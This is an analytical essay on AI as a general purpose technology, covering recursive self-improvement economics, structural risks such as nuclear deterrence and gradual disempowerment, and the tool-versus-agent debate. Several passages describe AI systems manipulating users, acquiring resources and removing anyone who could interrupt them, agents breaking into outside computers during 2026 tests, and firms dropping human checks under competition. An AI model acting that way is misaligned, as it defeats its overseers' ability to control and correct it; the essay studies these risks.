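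### A model of the feedback loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power. They start with algorithmic efficiency, A. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing, A doubles. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. In the simplest version of the model, progress accelerates by itself if

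ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1.

Here Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, and C is the capability of AI systems. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. For example, ε(Ȧ,A) is the percentage change in the rate of improvement when A rises by 1 per cent. It measures how past discoveries affect new ones, and it is usually well below 1 because researchers find the easy ideas first. The product of the other two elasticities measures the extent to which better algorithms help further progress by making AI a better researcher.

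Suppose ε(Ȧ,A) is 0.4 and the product is 0.8. The total is 1.2, so each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by about 15 per cent and the next doubling takes about 13 per cent less time. If the first doubling took 8 months, the second would take about 7 and the third about 6. A would then grow to infinity in a little over five years. Cunningham and colleagues call growth to infinity in finite time an intelligence explosion. If the product were 0.4 instead, the total would be 0.8, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

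No real quantity grows to infinity, so something would have to stop the acceleration. It could stop because AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose training an AI model requires two processes, each using 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process to 5 units, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if AI cuts it to zero, the total is still 50, so overall efficiency can never more than double. The economic model would then predict a spurt of growth that ends unless AI becomes able to improve the other process.

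Research tasks that only humans can do could have a similar effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of improvement in AI. Efficiency gains let a company run more automated researchers, but unless AI also learns to do more kinds of task, progress eventually depends on the tasks left to humans. Capability gains let AI take on more of those tasks, but without efficiency gains the same amount of computing power has to cover them all, and the number of automated researchers stops growing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several growth models in which such "weak links" prevent an explosion, and one in which automation proceeds fast enough to overcome them.

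Computing power could be another bottleneck, because AI companies use it to run many experiments to find out which ideas work. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion if these experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows yet whether they have to. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and extra researchers would not necessarily shorten that.

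### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress already meets their condition for continuing to accelerate by itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. On their assumptions, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from the older model to the newer one would have to make the company's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

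The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9 per cent for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

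This result is sensitive to its inputs. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point over the same range. The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 doublings across three areas of AI research, which would lower the threshold to between 8 and 13 per cent. The loop would therefore be strong enough today only if the engineers were right about the fourfold gain and the return to research were near the top of that range.

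Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI research were fully automated, returns stayed at 1.2 to 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared. These conditions are demanding, and several contributors work for companies trying to automate AI research.

### Which evidence separates the two views?

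Evidence from AI companies fits the AI Futures Project's expectations best. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. These are the company's own measurements, but if they are roughly right, automation inside Anthropic is moving much faster than electrification did.

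Still, a company can write far more code without making proportionally more discoveries. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That is twice the productivity gain they reported and at least four times the gain in METR's broader survey. Both sides could therefore accept all these figures. Faster improvement in algorithms would be better evidence of acceleration. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from a 1.5-fold to a tenfold improvement each year, but they use different methods and cover different parts of AI development, so they can't show whether the pace has changed.

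Most other firms have seen little effect so far, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If output grows less than productivity, firms will need slightly fewer workers. But copywriters and translators have already suffered substantial job losses, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

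These results are evidence against the prediction that AI would have transformed most firms by now. They are consistent with the AI Futures Project's forecast, which expects AI companies to accelerate first. They don't confirm Acemoglu's forecast, because the executives expected about twice his ten-year gain in only three years, though their expectations are weaker evidence than their reports of the past.

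The number of people who have tried AI also fits both views, but the share of working hours in which they use it is better evidence for deciding between them. The 2024 study estimated that generative AI had raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies a gain of about 25 per cent for each hour of use. If people used AI for 10 per cent of their working hours with the same gain, labour productivity would rise by 2.5 per cent. If they did so within a few years, it would be hard to argue that diffusion must take decades. If the share stayed low and barely changed even as models became much better, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

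AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and Anthropic's has grown faster. The AI Futures Project suggests what users will pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them. But revenue can triple for several years from a small base while most customers hardly change how they work. Five more years of tripling, however, would multiply revenue by 243, which would be hard to reconcile with slow diffusion. Investors provide most of the money AI companies spend, so this spending partly reflects what investors expect AI to become.

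AI companies still depend on the outside world for places to put their computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress depends on more computing power, such opposition could slow AI research as well as the spread of its results.

AI could also accelerate in some fields while most of the economy changes slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration everywhere, because AI can improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software. It might still not get much better at running a hospital. But the gains could spread if an AI system that was good only at research discovered, for instance, how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

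## Which risks does the general purpose technology framing show, and which does it miss?

People who see AI as a general purpose technology tend to look for harm that builds up as millions of people and organisations adjust to an invention. The combustion engine, for example, took decades to reach most households and still did enormous harm by changing the climate, which its developers did not intend. People who see AI this way are less likely to look for harm that a single AI system, or one person using it, could do before the technology has spread.

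### Harm without a culprit

Dafoe uses the combustion engine to explain structural risk because it is hard to blame any one person for suburbs, blitzkrieg or climate change. A family that buys a car can live further from work, where land is cheaper. Shops follow, bus routes lose passengers and close, and the next family to arrive has to buy a car. Each of these decisions was reasonable, but together they made a place where it is hard to do anything without driving. Climate change is similar, since no single driver's emissions make a measurable difference.

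Blitzkrieg is a less clear example, because German leaders were to blame for choosing to invade. But the internal combustion engine increased the reward for attacking, since tanks and lorries could break through a front and advance before the defenders regrouped. So a technology can make a harmful choice more tempting even when somebody is clearly responsible for that choice.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. They suggest asking whether AI makes defensive preparations look offensive, or forces people to trade safety for performance. Competition also affects how people use AI. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. Under such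 pressure, a military could buy these weapons even if it knew they were prone to accidents.

Calling a risk "structural" can also excuse the people who contribute to it. In a discussion of the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggested that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. But an AI company that cuts corners in a race may still deserve blame, even though it is responding to incentives. Asking whether the risk would remain if one person behaved better helps to find a remedy, but it doesn't settle who is to blame.

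### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear war is the most direct route from structural risk to catastrophe. Deterrence requires each state to be able to retaliate after an attack, so states hide some of their missiles, for example on submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report the concern that AI could help a rival find them by collecting and processing more data.

Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and a rival could attack safely only if it found all of them. If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, its chance of finding all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If better sensors and software raise the chance for each to 95 per cent, the chance of finding all ten rises to about 60 per cent. A fairly small improvement in detection can therefore remove most of the country's protection.

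In a crisis, a country that fears losing its submarines has a reason to use its missiles while it can, even if its rival hasn't attacked and it wants only to defend itself. Dafoe adds that cyberweapons could threaten the systems that command nuclear forces, and that autonomous systems on each side could escalate a conflict in a "flash". But the fear of losing submarines could start a war even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting.

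How likely this is depends on whether AI helps those searching for submarines more than those hiding them, and much of the evidence is secret. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. That is reasonable for one essay, but it means the best-known account of AI as a general purpose technology omits one of the quickest ways it could kill a great many people.

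### When a state expects to fall behind

AI could also make war more likely by changing which states are strong. Dafoe points to the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger.

Suppose states A and B both want a region that yields 100 a year for the next ten years. A war would cost each of them 100, and the winner would keep the region. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning today. B is adopting military AI faster, so A's chance will fall to 30 per cent by next year.

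If A attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = 600, and B can expect 0.3 × 1,000 − 100 = 200. Both would do better if A took 700 and B took 300 without a war. But next year, B could expect 0.7 × 900 − 100 = 530 from fighting, so it would have no reason to leave A more than 370 of the remaining 900. Even if A collected the whole 100 this year, waiting would give A at most 470. A therefore attacks, although both states know of a peaceful division they would prefer.

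If A's chance of winning fell by less, to 60 per cent, B could expect 260 from fighting next year and might leave A as much as 640. A could then get up to 740 by waiting, including this year's 100, so peace would be possible. If military AI takes decades to spread, as electric motors did, the balance of power may change slowly enough for states to renegotiate. A rapid change would be more dangerous, even if the AI worked perfectly.

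The history of electrification also suggests that the state with the best AI models won't necessarily gain the most power. Factory owners benefited fully from electric motors only after they redesigned their factories, and armed forces may similarly have to change their training, supply and command to benefit fully from AI. A government that compares only the leading models could misjudge which rival is gaining power, and such misjudgements can lead to war.

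### Workers, voters and surveillance

Within a country, AI could reduce labour's share of income while making it cheaper to watch people. Citizens influence governments partly by voting and partly because governments need their work. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI did most of the work, a strike would do less damage, and a government could raise its revenue from a few companies. If AI also read everyone's messages, the police could find the organisers of a protest before it began.

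These changes are more dangerous together. A government that still needs workers has some reason to keep them content, even if it can watch everyone, and it has to worry about revolt if it no longer needs workers but can't watch them. Dafoe thinks that, in the extreme case, AI could make possible a worldwide totalitarian system that nobody can remove. That would require labour to lose much more of its value than it has so far. Most executives in the 2026 survey said AI had not affected employment at their firms.

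Even without such an extreme outcome, weaker democracies could make other disasters more likely. Dafoe calls such a condition an existential risk factor and compares it to smoking. Someone who wants to prevent deaths from cancer may achieve more by reducing smoking than by paying for chemotherapy. Similarly, a society will find it harder to govern advanced AI if its citizens can't agree on basic facts, as arguably happened with social media.

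Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of the same harms, including inequality, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. They think these harms are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. People who see AI as a general purpose technology can therefore disagree about how bad the damage could be. Dafoe disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about whether societies can recover. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the Industrial Revolution brought exploitation and harsh working conditions, but that socialism rose in response.

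### Competition that wears away values

Competition could cause people to lose things they value even if nobody decides to give them up. Dafoe calls this value erosion. AI developers in a race may neglect safety, and he extends this reasoning to any value that makes a competitor less effective, such as privacy or equality.

Suppose some firms let their staff overrule AI decisions, which is slow and expensive, and these firms grow by 10 per cent a year. Other firms don't allow this and grow by 20 per cent. If the second group starts with a tenth of the market, it will have about half after 25 years and about nine tenths after 50. The firms that kept staff in control will then be a small part of the economy, even if no firm has changed its policy.

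The calculation assumes that nobody intervenes for 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to the bottom are an old problem and that regulators know how to deal with them. American steamboat, meatpacking and mining companies once neglected safety because other people bore much of the cost, until regulation shifted it to the companies. Safety can also help a company compete. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo had a cautious reputation and the best safety results, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

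Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently from cars. People can usually identify the manufacturer after a car crash, but researchers still disagree about which social harms recommendation algorithms have caused. Value erosion is therefore more likely where damage is gradual and hard to trace. The loss of privacy, or of people's ability to make their own decisions, seems closer to the harms of social media than to a car crash.

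Competition between countries is harder to control because no regulator has authority over them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a country that uses AI carelessly will suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, which caused no arms race, rather than with nuclear weapons, which did. This is a good argument about civilian accidents, but it doesn't apply to the military race that Work described, since a state may accept more accidents at home to avoid losing a war.

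### Disempowerment without a rebellion

In *Position*, a 2025 conference paper usually known as *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues combine these dangers into the strongest case that AI could cause a catastrophe without rebelling. They argue that the economy, culture and states serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that dependence weakens, and so do people's means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy.

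The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that earned most of their money without human workers could press for laws that suited them. A state that taxed those companies would depend less on its citizens, and might do little when they objected. AI systems could produce most of the films, news and conversation that shape what citizens want and whether they think people should remain in charge. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because it could happen even if every system did what the organisation using it had asked.

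In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, described what this might be like. If people's only income came from the state, they would get ahead by persuading the government to give their group more, and many would in effect become full-time activists. They might also have to compete with virtual beings, because the resources that support one person could run a huge number of simulated minds that seemed more sympathetic or more moral.

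The main objection is that people with power would notice they were losing it. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, shareholders and ministers could ask the AI whether a new arrangement would take away their power, and reject it if so. The likely result would be a small group of people with extraordinary power, which would be terrible for everyone else, but humans would still be in control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI were aligned, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

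Competition could lead people to knowingly give up control of AI. Suppose one company tells its AI to make the company as strong as possible, and a rival gives its AI the same instruction but requires that people stay in charge. If that requirement holds the rival back at all, the first company has an advantage. Its managers may understand that they are giving up control and do it anyway, because they would otherwise lose to a company that did. This is a case of value erosion, in which the value that competition erodes is human control.

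Whether the reply works depends on how much of a burden it is for people to stay in charge. Having managers understand and approve each decision would be slow. But AI could run the whole company while its owners still chose how to spend the profits and could dismiss the AI, and keeping this final authority might be only a small burden. For the reply to succeed, the final authority must also be a large burden or become a formality.

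Authority can become a formality. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends it. But English kings noticed when they were losing power. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II fled after an invasion that many of his subjects welcomed. This history is much better evidence that a title can outlast the power behind it than that powerful people would let this happen quietly.

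The objection is therefore strong against the claim that all humans would lose control, but weaker against the claim that most would. Part of the disagreement over gradual disempowerment is about whether the second outcome is bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. In the discussion *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter argued that humanity's potential would technically survive even if a billionaire took over the earth and killed almost everyone else, because the AI systems would still obey a person. Another found this disgusting and thought it would be a terrible loss of human diversity and values.

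Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues instead that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. For example, people who lose their jobs may strike, form political parties or demand bans. Jedlička borrows a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The local campaigns that stopped American data centres in early 2026 are a small example of people refusing.

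Resistance makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely. But Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to weaken resistance, by giving states more influence over what citizens believe and making it harder for them to organise. Timing therefore matters a great deal, because people have far more power if they object while companies and governments still need them. Jedlička doesn't think resistance would make the transition safe either, since he thinks major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI.

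### Harm before AI has spread

In most of these accounts, harm grows as more organisations use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor trace risks mainly to deployment, so they don't think faster progress in AI methods by itself means greater danger. But an AI system can also do harm while its developer is training or testing it, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 when their agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Figures on how many firms use AI don't measure this risk.

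Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer. They expect organisations to try an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They also think the defences people need against human attackers would help against an AI system that escaped.

That is a good reply to stories in which an obviously defective system ends up running the world. But it relies on early failures being small, and the size of a failure depends on what a system can access during the test, not on how many customers it has. A defender of this argument could count a company's own tests and research as deployment, but then the speed of progress in AI methods would matter again, because the most capable systems usually run inside AI companies before anyone else can use them.

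### Attackers who don't need to reorganise

The case for slow diffusion depends on the obstacles that organisations face, such as training staff and satisfying regulators. Criminals face few of these obstacles. Someone sending fraudulent emails can start using a new AI model in an afternoon, and can profit even if most attempts fail. The slow spread of AI through hospitals and banks is therefore weak evidence of how soon people will use it to attack them, and it may mean that these institutions are slow to adopt better protection.

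Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI models to prevent such attacks. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will sell shoes or steal passwords with it. The two would rely instead on defences such as email filters and safer web browsers, which already protect people from human criminals. Many of these defences don't require every hospital to reorganise, since an email provider can improve its filter for all its customers at once. The objection is stronger where each potential victim has to replace its own old equipment.

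### Sudden jumps in capability

People who expect AI to resemble electricity may also expect to have enough time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, but their argument about slow diffusion would still apply. They also warn that a jump in test scores can mislead. The American bar exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, so GPT-4's reported score in the top 10 per cent was a poor measure of whether it could do a lawyer's job.

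These are good reasons to doubt that a better model would transform the whole economy within a year. They are weaker for uses where only a few organisations matter. A navy that could suddenly track its rival's submarines with AI would change the nuclear balance even if no other organisation adopted the technology. Research inside AI companies is another example.

Expectations can change faster than technology. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who believe their bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail, even if it was sound. He uses "social singularity" for an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect technology to reach a threshold. For instance, a government might attack a rival because it believed, perhaps wrongly, that the rival was about to develop a decisive AI system. Data on how widely people use AI would be a poor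 guide to that danger.

### Is electricity the right comparison?

The most fundamental objection to the general purpose technology framing is that earlier technologies such as steam engines, dynamos and computers didn't choose what to do. Economists can study how long it took firms to benefit from them, but their history provides almost no evidence about what happens when a technology can pursue a goal and look for a way around a safety rule. Domesticated animals are a partial exception because they pursue goals, but they never became better than people at planning.

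Narayanan and Kapoor reject treating AI as something like a separate species. In their view, people became powerful because of their technology, not because their brains improved, and people using AI will continue to become more powerful. They do not think AI systems will be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. Where a task requires superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic systems and leave people in charge of the whole. A defender of their view can add that the species comparison has no track record, because nobody has ever observed humans create a more capable species.

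But this defence assumes that people will keep control of their AI systems, which critics doubt. A person with an AI assistant is more capable than the assistant alone only if the person still contributes something, and more powerful only if the assistant does what the person wants. The history of electricity can't show that either condition will hold.

Choosing a comparison for each question is more useful than relying on one for all of them. Electricity is a reasonable guide to how long a hospital might take to reorganise around AI. Corporations and bureaucracies may be a better guide to systems that pursue goals and make their own decisions. People created these organisations, but they can do things that none of their members would choose alone. Governments have spent centuries developing audits, courts and elections to control them, with mixed results, even though the organisations needed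 people to carry out their decisions.

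## What is tool AI, and why might tools turn into agents?

One way to keep control of a very capable AI would be to let it give advice and leave every action to a person. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed this while explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute wanted researchers to work out in advance how to give such an AI goals compatible with what people want. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. People could test an AI that only gave advice and correct its mistakes.

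### Two procedures

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as procedures that begin with the same calculation.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Step 1** | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data |
| **Step 2** | Report that action, its likely effects and other actions that score well | Carry out that action |

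His example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. A self-driving car could make the same calculation and then drive the route itself.

The difference in safety comes from the second step, because an agent's mistake can do damage before anyone notices, while a tool's mistake is at first only a bad suggestion. Karnofsky also saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user. Google Maps ranks routes, but its procedure does not include getting drivers to choose the top one, so a misleading map would not improve its score.

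He thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, because practically all software could run this way and most of it did. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied later that year that people mostly notice the software that involves them in decisions. A computer reallocates memory and a car's stability control corrects a skid without anyone's approval. In his view, developers involve a person only when the advice is worth the trouble and delay, which it usually isn't.

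Turning a tool into an agent may also take very little work. In emails published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, imagined connecting a question-answering AI to a simple "master" program. The program repeatedly asks the AI which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends whatever the AI suggests. The AI only answers questions, but the two programs together are an agent. Karnofsky agreed that such a conversion would probably work. He was more worried that a person would use the AI's answers to take over the world, so he didn't think tools were safe for just anyone to use.

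### How much protection does approval give?

Yudkowsky's main reply was that reporting a plan is much harder than it sounds. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. An AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and biologists might have no way to confirm that the protein would work. They could refuse to make it, but if they went ahead, they would be trusting a plan they couldn't check.

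Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, points out that the best plan for a large task might consist of funding one laboratory, emailing one politician and typing a long series of commands. A person would have to judge that plan from the AI's summary. A programmer could require the AI to summarize its plans clearly, but would then have to define a good summary. If the programmer defined it as one that people would later agree was good, a plan that manipulated people into agreeing would score well.

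Whether a tool would mislead people depends on exactly what it maximises. Suppose a hospital's AI can recommend treatment X, which works better, or treatment Y, which patients find less frightening.

| Recommendation | Patients who accept | Cured if they accept | Cured overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Y | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Y, with its benefits exaggerated | 99% | 60% | 59.4% |

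If the AI looks for the treatment most likely to cure a patient who takes it, it recommends X, and exaggeration makes no difference. If it looks for the message most likely to lead to a cure, it recommends Y and exaggerates, although nobody told it to mislead anyone. Karnofsky's procedure is the first type. Drexler (2019) also argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can optimise advice for the results of following it without optimising it to be persuasive. But he warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. A company that trained its AI on how often customers accepted its advice would be moving towards the second type.

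Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI could find good plans by scoring every option. Even Google Maps doesn't consider every route, and nobody has a list of all the ways to cure a disease. An AI would have to decide which ideas to explore and perhaps invent new methods of exploring them. In his example, Rubik's Cube, mathematicians took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and 15 more to write a program that could solve any position in 20. They succeeded by inventing better ways to search, and an AI that outdid them would need to be able to do the same.

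In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky answers in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reprint of this part of the critique, that the claim is vague and doesn't explain why a powerful search can't end in a report, as it does in existing software. Chess programs support his point, since they search extremely hard for a winning move without trying to influence anything beyond the board. But a chess program can only choose legal moves, while a search for ways to cure a disease has no such limit and might turn up plans that use the researchers themselves.

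### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI systems by what people would let them do. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles, genies and sovereigns with tools. The table applies these types to the hospital that uses AI to buy drugs.

| Type | What it does | What it would do for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Say which drugs will run short |
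| Genie | Carries out a command | Buy enough antibiotics for the winter, then wait for another command |
| Sovereign | Acts on an open-ended mandate | Keep the hospital supplied for years in whatever way works best |
| Tool | Runs like ordinary software, with no goal of its own | Display possible orders and their likely effects |

An oracle and a tool could look identical to the hospital's staff, but people who write about oracles often imagine an agent whose goal is to answer well and whose makers have to confine it. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, notes that an oracle could make its answers more accurate by making the world easier to predict. For instance, an oracle that forecast demand for drugs would make fewer errors if it persuaded the hospital to stop treating unusual cases. Karnofsky thought his tool would avoid this problem because it has no goal of answering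 well.

Bostrom doubted that a very capable tool would stay free of goals. In passages that Gwern quotes, he described software that receives only a definition of success and must find a solution. To search well, the software may first plan its search, including what data to gather and how to use its computing power. A sufficiently capable program might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build an agent openly, because programmers could more easily see which goal would determine its behaviour.

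Such a plan can do harm only if something carries it out. Software that can rent computers over the internet could start carrying out the plan during its search, before it reported anything, whereas software on a single unconnected machine could only include the plan in its report. Bostrom's argument is therefore a good reason to control what a tool can access while it is calculating, as well as what it can do afterwards. Gwern thought the danger of hidden planning was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents.

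### Why many goals favour the same means

Bostrom's example of software that looks for more computers illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means are useful for many different goals. Someone who wants to cure cancer and someone who wants to win an election both benefit from money, and neither can succeed if they die first. Similarly, an AI with almost any ambitious goal could do better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Caplan (2016), an economist who debated the subject with Yudkowsky, quotes Yudkowsky's standard example of an AI that maximises the number of paperclips. The AI "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" that it could use for paperclips.

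*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that tools, as well as agents, could produce harmful plans. The post retells a conversation with John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, who imagines a list of every plan that would cure cancer. Most of the plans involve gaining resources, and most ways of gaining resources conflict with other things people value. An AI that merely picked a plan from the list would therefore probably pick a harmful one, even if it had no goals and took no action.

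A person could read the plan and reject it, but how much this helps depends on how often the AI proposes harmful plans. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 of the plans that would work is harmless, and a reader rejects 95 per cent of harmful plans and no harmless ones. Out of 1,000 plans, the reader would approve the harmless one and about 50 harmful ones, so an approved plan would still be about 98 per cent likely to be harmful. If half the plans were harmless, the reader would approve 500 harmless plans and 25 harmful ones, so an approved plan would be about 5 per cent likely to be harmful.

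Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of the post that Wentworth's argument would apply equally to winning a chess game against a grandmaster. Most conceivable ways to guarantee a win might involve bribing or drugging the opponent, yet people have built superhuman chess programs that only choose moves. Other commenters answered that chess, unlike curing cancer, is isolated from the rest of the world. Ngo agreed that some tasks might require a dangerous agent, but he asked why the danger should begin with curing cancer rather than with something much harder. He accepted that a more agentic system would do most tasks better, but he hoped that the first AI able to do a valuable task would not need to be very agentic.

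In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could be good at science without a strong tendency to pursue goals. Ngo pointed out that evolution shaped people to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science. An AI trained mainly to understand the world might therefore be a better scientist than people are, with much less tendency to pursue goals. Yudkowsky thought that doing science and pursuing goals have more in common than Ngo realised. He compared them to driving red cars and driving blue cars, since training a system to be good at one makes it nearly as good at the other.

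*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* gives a reason to agree with Yudkowsky. Difficult new science involves obstacles that nobody can list beforehand, so an AI that did it would have to keep adjusting its actions until it reached the intended result. The argument applies most clearly to an AI that runs a research project for months. It is less convincing for an AI that answers one question at a time while scientists run the project, and much useful work could be done that way.

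Drexler accepts that gaining resources helps with a wide range of goals, but not that it helps with all of them. He starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal. Yudkowsky uses the thesis to argue that a very intelligent AI would not automatically be kind. Drexler argues that, if the thesis is true, a very intelligent AI could also have a modest goal, such as translating a contract in ten minutes on one computer. Taking over a data centre would barely improve the translation.

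### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler's larger proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, is that society could get superhuman ability at almost every task from many bounded services. One service might translate, another design engines, and another check those designs for faults. Some services could be agents, but like the others they would be products that people use for particular tasks. Drexler offers this partly as a description of how companies already develop AI and partly as a recommendation.

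Bostrom argued that a modern economy has too many jobs for anyone to write special software for each one, and that many jobs would change before the programmers had finished. He concluded that there would be great demand for software that could learn new jobs by itself. Drexler's answer is a service that develops new services. If a hospital needed software for a new kind of scan, people would describe the task and AI would help to build and test a system for it. Each new service could also speed up AI research, so AI could improve rapidly without any one system rewriting itself.

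Drexler argues that under these conditions a single, all-purpose agent would have little to offer. By the time somebody could build a dangerous one, others would already have services of similar ability to defend themselves with. He also argues that developers can limit the information and resources each service receives, and have some services check the work of others.

The main objection is that services combine into agents. Suppose the hospital buys one service that forecasts shortages, one that compares prices, one that places orders and one that finds an alternative when an order fails. Each has a narrow task, but when the hospital connects them, they form a system that keeps it stocked, detects obstacles and works around them without anyone's approval. Even one service can be enough, since Tallinn's master program needed only one and a loop.

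Drexler replies that a group of agents need not behave like a single agent with a single goal. Government departments, for example, often obstruct one another. The reply is fair if different people control the services, or if some services exist to restrain the others. It is weaker if one company owns the whole chain and adjusts every part to reduce the same cost, because the company then gives the chain a common goal. Drexler says researchers need to study how to prevent collections of services from acting like agents. He also expects the services to bring other dangers, since they could help people build dangerous agents, strengthen bad actors and make products more addictive.

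### The cost of waiting for people

Gwern makes two arguments that people will choose agents over tools. The first is economic and relies on Amdahl's law, the principle in computing that the steps left unimproved limit how much faster a whole process can get. If a human check takes up half the time a trading firm needs for each trade, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed, while a competitor that drops the check doesn't face that limit.

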